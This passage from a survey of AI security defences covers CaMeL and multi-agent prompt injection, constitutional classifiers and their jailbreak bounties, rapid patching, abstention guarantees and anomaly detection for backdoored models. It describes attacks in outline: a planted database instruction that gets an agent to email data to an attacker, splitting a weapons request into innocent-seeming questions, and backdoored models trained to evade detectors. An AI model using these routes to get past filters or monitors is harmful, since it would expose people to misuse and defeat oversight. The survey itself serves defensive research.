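Tallam and Miller also describe side channels, in which information leaks through the program's behaviour. Suppose a plan contains a loop that requests a web page n times, where n is secret. No request contains n, but whoever runs the website can learn it by counting the requests. An error message that appears only when a secret has a certain value also leaks information. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting such loops and handling errors and successes identically.

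CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked one agent for information about job applicants from a database, then asked another to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the Slack agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and added a step to email the attacker.

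Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the tags attached to the data. In their benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent separately does leave a vulnerability, but the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

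### Who writes the permissions

A developer who trains an agent has to supply examples of attacks, whereas CaMeL requires someone to specify which actions are allowed, with which data and for whom. Willison quotes the designers acknowledging that users have to write and maintain these policies. After two decades of work on application security, he says he is nervous about any system that makes ordinary users think about such rules. If the rules are too strict, the agent keeps asking for approval, and a tired user may start approving everything.

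Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to have duplicated and inconsistent rules. They propose three levels of risk. The agent could read a calendar freely, would ask for quick confirmation before moving a file on the basis of untrusted data, and would need stronger approval before sending money. This reduces the number of questions, but somebody still has to assign each action to a level.

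Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without policies, because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary and affected the results. They therefore tested only whether an attacker can change the plan. The experiments don't show how well CaMeL stops an attacker who swaps an address within the plan, because that depends on the policies.

Listing permitted actions is still easier than listing attacks. An agent has a finite number of tools, and a company can forbid sending payroll data to outsiders without imagining every way an attacker might ask for it. The rule also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they need the forbidden action. But the list has to reflect what people want in each situation, and this rule would also block a legitimate request to send payroll data to a new outside accountant.

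### Later permission-based systems

Some newer systems make policies more expressive. In Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a company's security agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network:

$$\text{Always}\big(\text{isolated}(host)\Rightarrow \text{approved}(host)\big)$$

CaMeL checks a policy only when the agent is about to use a tool, so it might not detect the missing approval until the end of a long investigation. CaMeLoT checks the plan before anything runs. It translates the program into a map of possible states and uses a standard verification tool to look for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it sends the path to the planner, which can add the missing step. It can also enforce rules that something must eventually happen, such as closing every ticket the agent opens. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some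 safe plans.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner writes the whole program in advance, with branches for what the screen might show. A separate model then examines the screenshots, and the system stops if another check suggests that someone has tampered with them.

Damianakis and Psounis tested Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three other systems that limit an agent from outside the model. They replayed injections that had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3.6-35B. With the defences in place, 7.7%, 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections still worked, respectively. The defences also cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. Since the attacks were replays, an attacker who adapted them to each system could have done at least as well.

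## Filters trained on written rules about forbidden content

Permissions protect an AI agent against injections because an injection has to make the agent do something, such as send an email. They don't help against a jailbreak, where the user wants information and the answer itself does the harm. To stop jailbreaks, Anthropic built filters whose training starts from written rules about what its model may and may not discuss, whereas the filters in the twelve-defence study learned from examples of attack prompts.

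### From written rules to a filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop people without scientific training from using a language model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell when an answer is wrong. The defence therefore concentrates on "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues built it in four steps:

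1. They wrote two lists of rules, which they call a constitution. The version for chemical weapons forbids conversations about obtaining, producing or weaponising the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It allows school chemistry, common medicines, batteries and many other topics.
2. A language model without safety training wrote questions on all of these topics, and then answers to them.
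3. Other programs reworded and translated these examples and recast some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Sharma and colleagues trained two filters on the results, along with a pool of ordinary harmless text. One filter reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the model's answer as the model writes it.

The list of allowed topics even includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, because this filter is meant to block only forbidden chemistry. Adding examples from that list made the filters over 40% more robust. A filter that confuses allowed and forbidden chemistry needs a lenient threshold to avoid too many false alarms, so it misses more attacks.

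The output filter has to judge an answer before it is complete. After each token it produces a score z, which the function σ turns into a probability that the whole answer will be harmful. By the end of training, the prediction after t tokens is

$$p_t=\max_{\tau\le t}\ \sigma(z_\tau)$$

The filter stops the answer once the maximum score passes a threshold. It uses the maximum because one high score is enough to end the answer, whatever would have followed. In 1.17% of 10,000 test attacks, harmful information got out before the filter stopped the answer.

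### Two months of human attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for finding security flaws). It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system's design, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

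A question counted as answered if the response contained at least half as many of the expected details as an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine reports answered more than six. When a response had to contain as many of those details as the unprotected model's answer, no report answered more than five questions.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. That is too much for a working product, so the test did not show whether a usable filter would hold up as well. One report from the test looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that a programming error outside the filters had let participants see up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged an answer.

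### A filter that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons that needed less compute and had many more allowed topics, and tested it on about 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The filters reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Some of the prompts used techniques absent from the training data, and some specifically targeted filters, but the test was still static.

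The filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, which was not statistically significant, and required 23.7% more computation. The false alarms mostly affected chemists. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a standard exam-style test and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger filters made fewer such mistakes, so a better model may be able to learn the boundary between allowed and forbidden content from the same rules.

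In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to attack a system protected by chemical-weapons filters. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make the system answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

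The filters therefore did not meet the standard set for them, but the challenge favoured the attackers in two ways. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

### Reading the question and the answer together

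Further testing showed that the design could miss harmful exchanges in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless, because one filter checked only the prompt and the other only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange" filter that reads the answer alongside the prompt. That filter needed 50% more compute, so they put a smaller filter in front of it to pick out the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total.

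The final version replaces the smaller filter with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already produces as it writes. Training a probe on whole conversations causes a difficulty. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful later. Ordinary training would teach the probe that the shared paragraph is 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position t in the text its own weight in the loss:

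$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here z̄ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens, and τ is a constant set to 1. If one position scores −2 and another scores 3, the first gets less than 1% of their combined weight. The probe is therefore barely penalised for scoring the opening paragraph as harmless, but heavily penalised for a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

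When the probe flags an exchange, a larger filter scores it too, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the filter's at 0.45. The table compares the four designs. A "serious" jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Attempts by human testers | Serious jailbreaks | Refusals in real traffic (%) | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
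|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Small filter, then exchange filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The final system clearly saves computation, adding only about 1% to what a large model needs to run, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, and if attempts are independent, there would still be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also says refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but its table lists 0.073% for the older design, which makes the drop about a third.

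No tester in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The filters in use

Anthropic has run filters of this kind on its more capable models since May 2025. Written rules have proved easy to revise. After the launch of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the rules for its biology filter to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the filter, which now blocks far fewer harmless requests.

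The worst known failure came from a setting that switched off the blocking, not from the rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters for biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who test and rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this access. The setting also switched off the records, so Anthropic had to search 133 million exchanges afterwards. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing.

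### Why the rules held up better than lists of prompts

A filter trained on forbidden content has to recognise the subject, which stays the same however the attacker asks, whereas one trained on attack prompts has to recognise tricks, and attackers can keep inventing those. The attacker also needs an answer that is still useful despite any disguise. Cunningham and colleagues tested how two disguises affected Claude Opus 4's answers to GPQA questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Attackers may still find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

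The written rules defined what the filters should protect, but the developers still needed to know something about how people would attack, so this approach is not entirely different from using lists of known prompts. Sharma and colleagues used known jailbreaks to vary their training examples, and more kinds of variation generally made the filters stronger. They also trained the input filter to block any attempt to teach the model a code, whatever the message contains, which is a rule about attacks rather than harm.

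To succeed here, an attacker also has to get through on nearly every question, whereas in the twelve-defence study hijacking one task was enough. In the first human test, only four reports got past the filter on the hardest question, while more than 30 did on the easiest. A filter like this would look much weaker if a single answer were enough to cause a disaster.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the point with a process of N steps, all of which have to succeed. They assume that a person with an unprotected model gets each step right 95% of the time. With the filters, they assume that the person gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one 40% of the time, and that a half-detailed answer leads to success in half of cases. The chance of completing the whole process is then

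$$(0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.5)^N=0.77^N$$

For a process with 50 steps, the filters cut the chance of success from about 8% to two in a million. For one with five steps, they cut it only from 77% to 27%. The formula does not account for real attackers being able to ask again after a mistake, so the 50-step result overstates the filters' effect.

### A harmless question in a dangerous series

Chemical weapons suit written rules unusually well, because an international treaty already lists the substances and few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make them. Most harms have no such list. Anthropic's September report on misuse of its models also covers fraud, surveillance and influence operations (Anthropic, 2026). A message asking someone to confirm their bank details may be fraud or routine business, depending on who sends it.

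*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty. When an attacker alters a photograph to fool a classifier, anyone can check whether the change was small and the label wrong. An attack on a language model succeeds if it produces a "harmful" answer, but nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". Researchers usually ask another language model to judge the answers, which makes the test partly circular. A defence could get a perfect score by using the same model as its filter and rejecting every answer that model judges harmful.

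Anthropic's tests have a milder form of this problem. Sharma and colleagues found that their grader had trouble telling general knowledge from instructions someone could act on. Very long answers could score points for detail without being very useful, so some of the best results in the human test probably exaggerate what the attackers obtained. In the public challenge, the grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions.

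Even a perfect grader would struggle with some questions. A student might ask how to keep a reaction mixture at a steady temperature, and the answer is in any textbook. The same question could also be one of 40 that together cover the production of a nerve agent, each asked in a separate conversation and none naming the product. The rules forbid helping with production, but no single exchange shows that the model is doing so.

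Rewriting the rule wouldn't solve this, because forbidding the question blocks students and allowing it lets the series through. The filter has no access to the other 39 questions or the reason for asking them. *Position*, a later version of the paper by Rando and colleagues, raises the same problem against the view that jailbreaks should be easy to prevent because some content is always forbidden. The filter still makes the attack somewhat harder, since dividing the work into the right 40 questions takes a good deal of chemistry knowledge, and the defence was meant to stop people who lack it.

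Developers can respond by looking at more than one exchange. In November 2026 Anthropic released a test version of a tool that detects misuse spread over many requests, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. The tool is for business customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't keep, and the data stays in the customer's own cloud. An attacker could presumably still divide the requests among several accounts or companies.

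Another addition, which relies less on a fixed list of topics, is to have Claude briefly assess after each response whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that this has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. At a 1% false positive rate, the self-assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the most serious ones. Those figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how much misuse both missed.

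### Patching after the first attack

A developer could also accept that some attacks will get through and try to stop each kind quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six kinds of jailbreak on three language models. They gave a language model one successful example of each kind, and it wrote up to 1,000 imitations per kind with other harmful requests. They then trained an input filter on the imitations and harmless prompts.

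The retrained filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold. It cut the rate for modified versions, such as the same trick with a different code, more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless prompts hardly rose. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on copies of the original examples, and 1.3% of the time when it trained on all the imitations. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that match the attacks, much like signatures for an intrusion detector. These patterns worked well on the same kinds of attack but considerably worse on the modified ones.

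The modified attacks closely resembled the known ones, so the test provides little evidence about a seventh kind of jailbreak, which would succeed until somebody noticed it. The experiment assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which requires records of the conversations and a workable definition of harm. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who know how the patching works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

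How much the first successful jailbreak matters depends on the harm it enables. If a jailbroken model insults someone, the developer can patch the filter and little is lost. Peng and colleagues warn that patching alone may not be enough when a single answer can do serious damage, because the developer can't take the answer back. Patching works better when an attacker needs a jailbroken model for weeks, since a patch can then interrupt the work. The makers of the written-rule filters also expected attackers to need long projects of this kind, and they recommend rapid patching alongside their own method.

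## Refusing inputs that look unfamiliar

Written rules and rapid patching both require someone to decide what counts as harmful. A developer could instead specify no threat and have the system abstain whenever an input looks unlike its training data. Network anomaly detectors work similarly and tend to raise too many false alarms. But theorists have found conditions under which a system that can abstain has a guarantee against every attacker.

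### Wrong answers and needless refusals

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for test inputs that may be anything at all. (Shafi Goldwasser later worked on undetectable backdoors with a different group.) One of their examples is a filter for explicit images. Spammers get past such filters by laying a large coloured rectangle over a picture, which no limit on small changes would cover. In their setting:

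1. The developer trains a classifier h on n labelled examples of ordinary inputs.
2. A new batch of n ordinary inputs arrives. An attacker who knows everything, including h, replaces as many of them as they like with anything they like.
3. The system sees the whole altered batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to answer.

The system has to keep both the share of the altered batch that it answers wrongly and the share of the original, ordinary batch that it would refuse small. It could easily bring the first to zero by refusing everything, or the second by answering everything. The system may refuse any number of the attacker's inputs, because if they are all nonsense it should refuse them all.

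The system needs the whole batch because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it. In Goodfellow's example, someone sends the same email a million times. Each copy may look ordinary, and only the number of copies is suspicious.

### How Rejectron decides what to refuse

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct labels follow some rule f from a known class of rules. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

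1. Choose a rule h from the class that labels every training example correctly.
2. Look for another rule c in the class that also labels every training example correctly, but disagrees with h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, refuse every input on which they differ and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label whatever remains.

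The correct rule f is always one of the candidates for c. If h still mislabelled more than a share ε of the batch, f would disagree with h that often, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never refuses a training example, so with enough training examples it will seldom refuse other ordinary inputs.

Suppose every input is a number between 0 and 100, and the harmful ones fill a single interval that the developer doesn't know. The 1,000 training examples are all harmless and lie 0.1 apart, so h classifies every input as harmless. Any interval that fits the training data must lie in a gap between two neighbouring examples.

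The attacker knows that numbers around 37.04 are harmful, and replaces 200 of the 1,000 test inputs with numbers between 37.0 and 37.1. With ε at 5%, Rejectron finds that an interval in this gap would change the labels of 20% of the batch, so it refuses everything in the gap. Every other gap contains about one test input, so Rejectron stops. It has refused all the attacker's inputs and will refuse about 0.1% of ordinary ones.

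The attacker could instead spread the 200 inputs over five gaps, 40 in each. Rejectron then refuses nothing, because no interval changes more than about 4% of the labels. But the harmful interval can lie in only one of the gaps, so h mislabels about 40 of the 1,000 inputs.

In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron can keep both numbers below

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2(2n)}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

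whatever the attacker does. Here d is the VC dimension of the class of rules. For intervals it is 2, because an interval can include both, either or neither of two numbers, but it can't include the outer two of three numbers and leave out the middle one. With δ at 1%, the formula gives about 22% for 1,000 examples, 7.6% for 10,000 and 0.9% for a million. The result in the example was much better than 22% because the formula has to cover the worst case.

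When test inputs resemble the training data, the error of ordinary learning shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Here the error bound shrinks with the square root of d/n, so making the bound ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes of rules no method can improve on this square-root rate.

They also tried a simplified version on handwritten letters. It trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and refuses those that clearly belong to the test batch. In one test, half the batch consisted of thousands of near-copies of a few letters that the letter-recognition classifier got wrong. The method made few errors while refusing few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that judges each letter alone, accepted the near-copies. However, the simplified version is designed to detect large groups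 of near-copies like these.

### Why practice rarely meets the conditions

The guarantee has several conditions, and the hardest to meet is probably that the class be small. A large neural network can have a VC dimension in the millions. If d is one million, lowering the bound to 10% takes nearly seven billion labelled examples and as many test inputs. With a million of each, the bound is above 100% and therefore useless.

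The correct rule must also belong to the class and stay the same after training. If the best rule in the class is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee that both numbers stay below about 3.5%. There may be no correct rule for requests to a chatbot, as with the student's chemistry question.

Many systems have to answer each input immediately, so they can't wait to collect a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that checking inputs afterwards could still help, for example by scanning a day's images and sending the refused ones to a person.

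Finally, the guarantee limits refusals only for inputs that resemble the training data. A system trained on one hospital's scans might satisfy the theorem but fail at another hospital by refusing most of its scans, even if nobody has tampered with them.

### Later guarantees

Some later work does not need a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, 2023) describes a model in which inputs arrive one at a time, and an attacker can insert any number of their own among the ordinary ones. The system predicts a label or abstains, and then learns the correct label. Every wrong prediction counts against it, but abstaining counts only on ordinary inputs.

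Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, found a nearly ideal method for a system that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. It keeps track of all the rules that still fit the labels so far, and computes a score for how much uncertainty they leave. For each new input, it works out what the score would be after either label. If both scores would stay high, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves the higher score, so a mistake always cuts the score by at least a quarter. Over T inputs, this gives

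$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad \text{average needless abstentions}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}$$

where the developer chooses β. For intervals and a million inputs, setting β to a million gives at most 96 mistakes and an average of at most two needless abstentions, even if the attacker reacts to every decision.

But nobody knows the distribution of ordinary photographs or emails. When the distribution is unknown and the attacker must choose the inserted inputs in advance, the best balance makes both numbers grow with √(dT), which is about 1,400 in this example, up to a constant factor. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no method can do fundamentally better for every class. The system also needs correct labels, at least after each prediction. In their example, a processor predicts which branch a program will take and soon receives the correct answer, but a malware scanner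 may never receive one.

Computing time is another obstacle. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that refusing a whole suspicious batch is no easier than picking out the suspicious inputs, if the method has to work for any training distribution. Both tasks are hard even for rules that divide the inputs with a single flat boundary, because an efficient method for either would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

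Some methods avoid this problem. Klivans and colleagues found an efficient method for flat boundaries if the developer can ask for the correct labels of chosen inputs during training. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) gives efficient methods that refuse whole batches for some simple neural networks. These methods need assumptions about the training data but none about the test data.

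### When nobody can learn what is unfamiliar

Rejectron may accept an unfamiliar input if the answer is right, so it doesn't have to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A detector of "out-of-distribution" inputs has a harder task, because it must flag every input of a new kind after training only on ordinary examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this is possible. They call the task learnable if some training method, as its training data grows, approaches the best available rule for every combination of ordinary and new inputs under consideration.

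If ordinary and new inputs can overlap, the task isn't learnable. Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and new ones from 8 to 12, so that an input of 9 could be either. If 10% of all inputs are new, ordinary inputs outnumber new ones in the overlap by 3.6 to 1, and the detector should accept a 9. If half of all inputs are new, new ones outnumber ordinary ones there by 2.5 to 1, and it should flag a 9. The training data contains no new inputs, so the detector can't learn from it which case applies. Whatever the detector does with a 9, it does worse than the best rule in one of the two cases, and more training data doesn't help. An attacker can create this overlap deliberately, as Khaddaj and colleagues did with their cats in hats.

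Even without the overlap, the task may not be learnable. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show that when new inputs may lie anywhere that ordinary ones don't, standard neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible CIFAR-10 pictures is finite, about 10⁷³⁹⁸, but "learnable" doesn't mean that anyone could collect enough examples.

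Detection is more feasible if the developer can assume more about the inputs. Fang and colleagues show that it can succeed when new images clearly differ from ordinary ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives a method for cases where everything between two ordinary inputs is also ordinary. Attackers have no reason to respect either assumption. They can also exploit a detector that relies on one score, such as a picture's average brightness. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, some changed distributions produce exactly the same pattern of scores as ordinary inputs, so the detector flags them no more often.

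### Unusual reasons for an ordinary output

An input can look ordinary and still make a model do something strange. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed examining how the model arrives at its output. (The center is a non-profit that works on AI safety, and ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or finding out what a model knows.)

The proposal's main example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show, and its developer has many trusted examples in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. On a new input, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, but this time because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection would find an explanation of the model's predictions on the trusted examples, then check whether that explanation also covers the new prediction.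 The researchers hope this would also catch a model that behaves well in training only so that it can misbehave later.

The trusted examples may include a few bad cases, so the researchers suggest a cautious rule. Suppose a model predicts a safe diamond for three reasons, which account for 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of the trusted cases, and the developer believes that at most 1% of them are bad. The first two reasons are too common to be bad, but the third might be, so the detector flags any new prediction that depends on it.

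The center suggested backdoors as a test because a backdoored model has two distinct mechanisms and the experimenter knows which inputs trigger the planted one. The detector receives the suspicious input as well as the model, so detection should be much easier than in TrojAI.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a broader test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character like Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when it named one like Bob. They trained detectors on each model's internal activity for easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could tell the two kinds of character apart on hard questions with new names.

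Many of the detectors measured how far the network's activity on a new question was from its activity on the trusted ones. Others estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is random guessing. The "best" columns show the most successful detector, chosen with hindsight, and a dash means Llama never learned to treat the characters differently.

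| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

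The detectors did well on arithmetic but often no better than chance on other tasks, and none worked on every task and model. They failed partly because, in the science and population questions, nearly all the easy answers happened to be "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", a difference unrelated to Alice or Bob. But the detectors also did poorly on the sentiment task, which didn't have this flaw.

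Detectors that were also given the unlabelled test questions did somewhat better. The best of these averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 for the best detectors without them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a report on related experiments, also found that judging whole batches worked better than judging inputs one at a time, which fits Goldwasser's argument for doing so. Its mechanistic methods did not consistently beat simpler ones that use only the network's activity.

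### Shaking the model's parameters

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid the model's internal activity altogether, because attackers can train a backdoored model to make that activity look normal. Their method has three steps:

1. Make many small random changes to the model's parameters.
2. After each change, record the loss on some trusted examples, and the loss on the new input, treating the model's original answer to it as correct.
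3. Flag the new input if its loss doesn't rise and fall together with the losses on the trusted examples.

If a network uses the same wing-recognising part to classify two pictures of aeroplanes, damage to that part should affect both classifications. The damage should have a different effect on the classification of a picture that the network labels "aeroplane" because of a planted trigger.

The method worked well on language models with backdoors. One model misbehaved whenever a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The method detected this with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best older detector. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read internal activity, it scored 1.00 against 0.91. That model was not trained to evade the new method, though, so this was not an adaptive attack.

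On image classifiers, the method scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.83 for the best older defence. The score combines the fall in attack success with any loss of accuracy, and a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave each detector its best score, which a real defender couldn't do. When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the score fell to 0.63. The method also takes far more computing than reading the network's activity once, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to double-check inputs flagged by a detector that needs less computing.

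### Whether "unusual" is easier to define than "malicious"

"Unusual process" has an advantage over "malicious input" as a specification. It refers to a particular model and set of trusted examples, so people could apply it without agreeing on what counts as harm. This works in backdoor experiments because the experimenters planted the second mechanism and know when it is active.

Outside such experiments, the definition is unfinished. A network never processes two different inputs in exactly the same way, so someone has to decide which differences matter. The Alignment Research Center wrote in 2022 that it did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". The newer detectors use measurable stand-ins for an explanation, and these can measure the wrong thing. In an earlier version of the quirky experiments, every trusted prompt named Alice and every anomalous one named Bob, so a detector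 could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection got worse on most tasks.

Even a perfect definition of "unusual" would not separate good from bad. Suppose the trusted examples include no attempts to steal the diamond, and the AI system later stops a thief with a new defence. The diamond stays on camera for a reason that never occurred in training, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

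The center tentatively suggests using several sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence works, both give normal readings because the diamond is safe, whereas a thief would have to fool each one separately. The detector could therefore accept new events as long as the readings are still normal because the diamond is safe. This makes the specification more precise, but the developer now has to say what the sensors should have in common.

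The theoretical limit that Christiano and colleagues found on recognising backdoor triggers applies here too. Every version of the method also needs trusted examples. Keenan and colleagues found that a small set is enough, and that detection gets worse only gradually if up to 5% of the set contains the attacker's trigger. But the developer has to trust the processes behind those examples as well as the outputs, and doesn't yet have a detector to check them with.
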